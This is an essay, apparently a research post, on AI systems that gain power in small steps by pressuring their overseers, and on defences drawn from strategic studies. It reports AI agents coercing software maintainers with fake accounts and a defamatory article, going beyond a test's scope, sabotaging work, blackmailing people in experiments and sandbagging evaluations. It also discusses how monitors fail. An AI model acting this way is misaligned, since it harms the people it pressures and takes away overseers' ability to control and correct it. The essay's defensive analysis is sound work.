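In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off. The model's task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations.

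UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that, in the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project. It then created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, whose approval it needed to get the code into the software. AISI says the incident caused no real-world harm.

An AI agent had pressured another maintainer five months earlier, outside any test. Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a free charting program downloaded about 130 million times a month. In February 2026 he rejected a change from an agent called MJ Rathbun because the project requires a person who understands the code to take part in any submission. The agent looked into his past work and personal information, then published an article accusing him of prejudice and insecurity. Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The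 Shamblog, 2026) that the article also presented invented details as fact.

Lynch and colleagues describe this as an attempt to coerce Shambaugh into reversing the decision. It was an odd attempt, because the agent did the harm first and apparently didn't promise to withdraw the article if he accepted the code. The article might still have worked as a threat to the next maintainer who considered rejecting the agent's code.

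The agent also risked little, because it was of a kind that runs on people's own computers, and no AI company could simply switch it off. Shambaugh at first thought that probably nobody had told it to attack him. The person running it later came forward, and the more they encouraged the behaviour, the less we can learn from the case about what an AI would do unprompted.

When criminals use AI for extortion, they choose the victim, set the demand and keep the money, so these cases don't show whether an AI would make threats for its own purposes. There seems to be no public record of an AI agent in ordinary use threatening to withhold a service until people gave it more access.

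### When a model suspects a test

A test is a good guide to how a model will behave elsewhere only if suspecting a test doesn't change what the model does. In the 2025 experiments, researchers asked models to consider first whether the situation was real, and some models blackmailed people less often when they suspected it wasn't. Salib concludes that models might behave worse in real use than in tests.

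Kutasov and colleagues' explanation for the blackmail suggests the opposite. If a model reads its instructions as the opening of a story, it may do things to a fictional Kyle that it wouldn't do to a real one. Results from the later sabotage scenario don't settle the matter. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it might be in a test. It secretly sabotaged the work in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, a difference too small to mean much.

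Claude models have become more aware of tests. For the system card of Claude Mythos 5.2, the safety report published with the model, Anthropic analysed the model's internal workings during simulated audits. In 43 per cent of the audits, the model seemed to treat the situation as a test and to let this affect a choice, compared with 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, it is hard to know how far to trust a good result.

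A model can also mistake reality for a test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the July incident in a simulation. Mythos 5 often concluded, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results.

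Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model has written that it believes the situation is simulated. This seems right, since the maintainer in July was real whatever the model believed. Such statements also make a model's written reasoning less useful to its supervisors. Companies often use a second AI to read that reasoning and stop harmful actions, and UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening. At the port, the scheduler might describe a threatened delay as part of a drill, and a monitor might be unable to tell whether the scheduler believed it.

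## What can stop the sequence

If nobody can be sure what the scheduler believes, the ports need defences that work whatever it believes. Most ideas for such defences come from the study of conflict between states, and nobody seems to have tested them against an AI that makes repeated threats.

### Making a gain hard to get

A defender can threaten to punish a slice afterwards or make the slice hard to take, which strategists call *denial*. Maass argues for denial in *Salami Tactics*. A defender that relies on military punishment has to start a dangerous fight over something minor, and an opponent who knows this won't take the threat seriously. With denial, the opponent has to decide whether to start the fight.

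In 2016 NATO decided to send battalions to Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland. Maass thinks such forces do the most good if they can help hold the territory, rather than serving only as a tripwire. He also recommends spotting intrusions quickly and lengthening the time an intruder needs to establish control. He favours punishing intruders with a range of penalties that burden the defender less, such as sanctions and cyber operations, because the defender is more likely to carry them out.

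Punishment may work even less well on an AI. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) points out that an AI whose goals conflict with its owner's already has reason to expect the owner to switch it off or reprogram it. Threatening it with further penalties therefore adds little.

At the ports, denial could mean paying a second supplier to keep a rival system ready, or having staff schedule ships by hand one day a month. Both reduce what the managers would lose by cutting the AI off. In the example of the four demands, managers who had kept the old scheduling program could have refused to grant the veto.

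The managers could also make every permission expire unless a person renews it. If all accounts expire after 30 days, an AI that has quietly taken one will lose it without the managers doing anything, and will have to ask openly to get it back. That removes the main advantage of a fait accompli, as long as the AI can't renew accounts itself.

These measures cost money every year, and the port may never need them. Maass sees a dilemma here, because states tend to use salami tactics where the defender has only minor interests and may not want to pay for protection. Truck bookings are probably a minor interest for most ports. He also advises defenders to let the opponent see their preparations where this doesn't weaken them. That is awkward with an AI, because a scheduler that knows about the fallback could ask the managers to remove it.

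Denial can also weaken without anyone noticing. The second supplier might build its system on the same AI model, which could make the same demands. Renewals can also become a formality. People who have approved many requests in a row seem to get worse at spotting a dangerous one, so a manager who had to renew 400 permissions a month would probably approve them all.

### Where a line can hold

Schelling observed that when small trespasses grow into large ones by degrees, no single trespass is ever big enough to provoke a response. A difference in kind between one step and the next can provoke one. Goldstein quotes some of Schelling's examples of lines that have limited wars. A shoreline is a good stopping place because any attack across water is plainly a new step, while a line partway across an island leaves room for another small push. The distinction between nuclear and conventional explosives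 works in a similar way.

Such lines are somewhat arbitrary, and hold because each side expects the other to recognise them. Schelling called them *focal points*. If several people each have to pick a positive number, and win a prize only if they all pick the same one, they tend to pick 1, although any other number would work as well.

A complete ban is probably a better limit on an AI than a small allowance. If the scheduler may reorder ten ships a day without approval, it can ask for twelve, and later for fifteen. If it may never create accounts or change its own permissions, it has no slightly larger number to ask for. Managers who have agreed to give it ten minutes' warning of a shutdown will struggle to explain why fifteen would be intolerable, so it is easier to refuse any warning. These limits follow from Schelling's reasoning, but nobody has shown that they would hold against an AI.

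Goldstein doubts that people and AIs would share enough focal points. States at war spare each other's civilians partly because each has its own to protect, but AIs may have no civilians or cities. This objection seems weaker for permissions than for war, because people can withhold a permission without matching restraint from the AI. Goldstein also mentions that the physicist Leo Szilard proposed in 1955 to create focal points by publishing a list of penalties for hostile acts. The port could announce, for example, that the scheduler will lose its truck-booking access for a month if it creates an account without approval.

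Even a clear line needs someone willing to defend it. Maass notes that international law already prohibited conquest when Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990 and Russia seized Crimea in 2014. Schelling suggests that defenders remove their own opportunities to give way. For example, the Chinese Nationalist leader Chiang Kai-shek moved many of his best troops to the island of Quemoy, where they could hardly have escaped under fire, so an attacker had to assume that they would fight. Port managers could make themselves unable to grant certain permissions alone, perhaps by requiring a signature from a company that the AI can't easily disrupt, so that the AI would gain little by threatening them.

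Drawing only a few lines is better, because abandoning one makes the others less believable. Schelling recalls that after Rome failed to defend its Spanish ally Saguntum against Hannibal, it sought new allies in Spain. The Volciani, a people there, advised the Romans to look for allies where no one had heard of Saguntum.

### When a line starts the fight

A defender that can't back down may cause the conflict it wanted to prevent. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) describes two AIs that can each bind themselves to a demand before they bargain. If one insists on 50 per cent of a resource and the other on 70, they can't both get what they want and may end up fighting. This can happen because each must choose its commitment while uncertain about the other's. Managers with an unbreakable rule could have the same problem with an equally rigid AI.

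A strict rule can also be triggered by accident. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, President Kennedy announced that the United States would treat any nuclear missile launched from Cuba against a country in the Western Hemisphere as a Soviet attack requiring full retaliation. Schelling thinks this was probably inconsistent with Kennedy's own policy of matching the response to the provocation. Announcing it must also have made it somewhat more likely that a single explosion would start an all-out nuclear war. At a port with an equally strict rule, an account an engineer had created and forgotten could trigger a shutdown that nobody wanted.

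A commitment can instead depend on what the other side does, and *A high-level model of AI bargaining* includes this possibility. The port might suspend any unexplained account at once, but shut down the scheduler only if it resisted. A reader commenting on the post proposes partial penalties, in which each side destroys some of what the other takes beyond its share. Under these penalties, two AIs that each insist on 51 per cent end up with 47 per cent instead of losing everything.

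People are more likely to believe a threat if the response is small and automatic. Schelling notes that threatening rioters with a tank is not very credible because the threat is too large, so the army protected its tanks with mildly electrified bumpers. But an AI might accept a small penalty in exchange for a useful account, so the penalty has to outweigh whatever the AI could gain before people respond.

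### Counting the slices together

Managers can judge each request by everything the AI would hold if it were granted, rather than by what the request adds. Maass similarly recommends that states work out in advance at what point a series of small losses would threaten a core interest. To show how far such a series can go, he cites the United States, which began by wanting free trade on the Mississippi and eventually drove Spain out of Cuba.

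Whether keeping a running total of losses helps the defender depends on which losses it can still reverse. In the numerical example of Maass's condition for accepting a move, each move takes 4 from the defender, which also fears further losses of 6. Retaliating harms the defender by 10 and works half the time. Retaliating against a single move would save it 5 on average, less than the harm of 10, so it accepts the move. If retaliating could reverse every move so far, it would save 7 on average after the second move, 9 after the third and 11 after the fourth, so the defender would retaliate at the fourth. But if it could reverse only the latest move, the total would matter only if it made the defender more afraid of further losses.

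It helps if all of the AI's permissions expire on the same day. The managers can then take back old concessions along with the new one, and they have to review all of them together. That may make them more careful, since users of Claude Code reject whole plans far more often than single requests.

What the port would lose by cutting the AI off is a better measure than the number of permissions, because one administrator's account can matter more than fifty minor ones. In the example of the four demands, this loss starts at 4 and rises to 5, then 8, then 20. A ceiling of 10 would allow the first two concessions and block the third. The AI could then ask the managers to raise the ceiling to 11, so it needs to be one they won't raise. Mohseni proposes a similar measure for AI as a whole, tracking how much of the labour, chips and power that AI needs still requires people.

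It is much less clear who would keep count of the concessions. A state has one government to track its losses, though even there Maass warns against taking a domestic consensus for granted. An AI port scheduler might get a booking account from a terminal, crane data from a manufacturer and customs clearance from a government, and each would see only its own concession. The AI's supplier might see them all, but it probably earns more when customers let the AI do more. A regulator could keep a register, though for shipping it would need the cooperation of many countries. There seems to be no detailed proposal for who should do this. The closest is Salib and Goldstein's suggestion that AIs with legal rights could be required to disclose information to regulators, as public companies are.

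People might also ask other AIs to keep watch, but a result in Mohseni suggests this can fail if the monitors come from the same population as the AIs they watch. Suppose well-behaved AIs leave people 20 per cent of the resources they control, while misaligned AIs, whose goals conflict with people's, leave nothing and so spread faster. If monitors catch half of the misaligned AIs and take away 60 per cent of their resources, the average penalty is 30 per cent, and the misaligned AIs die out. But monitors from the same population catch fewer as misaligned AIs spread among them, and once more than a third of the population is misaligned, the misaligned AIs take over. Mohseni therefore recommends outside monitors. A port that wanted an AI to review its scheduler's permissions would do better to use one from an unrelated developer.

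### Halting, and binding the AI early

People can also stop before the AI becomes stronger. Suppose the present arrangement is worth 5 to people and 5 to the AI. A more capable AI would produce 20 in total, but would be strong enough to leave people only 3. In Mohseni's model, people would stop here, although both sides would gain if the AI could commit in advance to leaving people 8.

The two sides bargain over the terms of such a commitment, so the terms depend on how strong each side is at the time. Mohseni concludes that people should secure binding terms while they can still halt the transition. For the port managers, this means making the supplier guarantee the old scheduling program and the off-switch before the scheduler gets its first new permission, when they would still lose only 4 by cutting the scheduler off.

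The commitment has to bind a party that may later outthink whoever enforces it. Mohseni does not claim to have solved this problem. Once people have lost their leverage, any law that still binds the AI must be enforced either by another AI, whose care for people then matters, or by a constraint inside the AI itself, which is a form of alignment. Early terms may therefore restrain a port-scheduling AI quite well but do little to restrain an AI far more capable than its enforcers. A physical switch in a locked room seems harder for an AI to get around than a clause in a contract, though the AI could still talk someone out of using it.

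People also have to know when to halt. If they halt any AI whose abilities pass some level, a capable AI has a reason to perform badly in tests. In the model, if being allowed to continue is worth 10 to the AI and testers catch 70 per cent of concealment, the AI gains by hiding its abilities whenever doing so lowers its payoff by less than 3. Mohseni advises against basing the decision on capability alone. The port could instead try working for a day without the scheduler, and stop granting it permissions once such days became too expensive. The scheduler can hide its own skill more easily than the number of ships people unload without it, although it might interfere with the trial.

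Halting also means giving up any benefits of a better AI, and a port that halts alone may lose business to ports that don't. Goldstein recommends capping improvements in AI capabilities and limiting AIs' ability to improve other AIs. These limits would avoid putting one cautious port at a disadvantage, but only if most developers followed them.

### Bargaining over the source of strength

If the problem is that one side is growing stronger, the two sides can bargain over that growth directly. Chadefaux asks why a rising state would not give up some of its future power to avoid a war.

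Suppose the port managers and the AI divide something worth 1 in each of two periods, and the second period counts for 0.9 times as much as the first. A fight would harm each of them by 0.1. The managers would have a 70% chance of winning a fight now, but only a 20% chance once the AI has grown stronger. Fighting now is worth 0.7 × 1.9 − 0.1 = 1.23 to them. If they wait, the AI can give them everything in the first period, but in the second it will leave them only what a fight would then be worth, 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 1.09, so they fight now.

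Now suppose the AI makes the positional concession instead, giving up enough access that the managers would still win four times in ten in the second period. Waiting can then be worth as much as 1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 1.27 to the managers, so there is a peaceful deal they prefer to fighting. The AI also does better, because a fight now would be worth 0.3 × 1.9 − 0.1 = 0.47 to it, while a deal can be worth up to 0.67. Chadefaux proves that war never happens in this kind of model if the two sides can trade power freely.

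States have made such bargains. The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to limit their navies, which meant destroying 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. The treaty eased tension for a while, though Japan was at war with Britain and the United States by the end of 1941. In 1951 France, West Germany and four other countries put their coal and steel industries under a common authority, partly so that none of them could secretly prepare for war. Chadefaux suspects that many more such bargains leave no trace, because states that foresee a hostile reaction never build the weapons. That is plausible, but it makes the argument hard to test.

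At the port, the supplier could agree that the scheduler will give up an old permission whenever it gets a new one of similar importance. But some kinds of strength, such as knowledge and experience, are hard to hand over, though Chadefaux argues that they matter mostly in combination with material resources. This is partly true of an AI scheduler, which can't easily hand back what it has learned about the port's weaknesses but needs accounts and computing power to exploit them.

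Bargaining is harder over things that are useful as well as dangerous. Chadefaux doubts that China would slow its economic growth just to reassure its neighbours, and a port may be as reluctant to ask for a worse scheduler. New leaders can also abandon their predecessors' bargains, as the next version of the scheduler might. Making a bargain can be risky too. In 1930 someone tried to assassinate the Japanese prime minister, Osachi Hamaguchi, who had signed a further naval agreement that many in the army and on the political right considered treason.

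### Giving the AI something to lose

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. In one version of their model, a side gets 10 by destroying the other at once, but gains 4 from each round of honest trade, or 12 after three rounds. With other numbers like these it might take more rounds, but enough future trade would still outweigh a single victory.

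They reject the more obvious idea of simply giving AIs a right not to be switched off. In their model, the AI needs more than 1,000 to prefer obeying to fighting, and people need more than 3,000 to prefer this arrangement to leaving the AI alone. Both sides can have enough if there is 5,000 to divide, but not if there is only 3,999. The AI would also doubt that people would keep honouring the right, because people would lose whatever it gained. A right against being switched off is also a positional concession.

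Contract and property rights can be positional too, because an AI could spend its earnings on computing power, weapons or political influence. Salib and Goldstein accept that rights could make things worse if they helped a moderately powerful AI become so powerful that it no longer needed people or feared them. They reply that without rights such an AI would attack anyway, so at worst the rights postpone the conflict. But this reply depends on their model, in which AIs without rights either attack people or leave them alone. An AI that uses salami tactics instead makes small threats and waits, and property might help it make larger ones.

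To reduce this risk, Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights. These duties might forbid an AI to improve itself without human oversight or to invest in weapons. Salib and Goldstein would also refuse AIs any right to improve themselves, copy themselves freely or keep their activities private. Penalties would depend on how much a violation helped the AI become impossible to control, rather than on the harm done so far. This suits salami tactics well, because an unauthorised account may have harmed nobody yet, so ordinary damages would be close to nothing.

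The port could pay the scheduler for each ship it unloads on time, and take back some of the money if it creates an account without approval. This would give the managers a penalty milder than shutdown and the AI a reason to care about it. The arrangement works only while the AI expects to gain more from trade than from breaking the rules. Mohseni objects that the gains from trade disappear as the AI stops needing people.

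Salib and Goldstein would rather grant AIs rights too early than too late, partly because an early grant would show AIs that people meant to cooperate. They answer the worry that people could never take the rights back by arguing that people would unite to do so if AIs did something very frightening, such as trying to seize power and failing. But an AI that gained power in small enough steps might never do anything that frightening.
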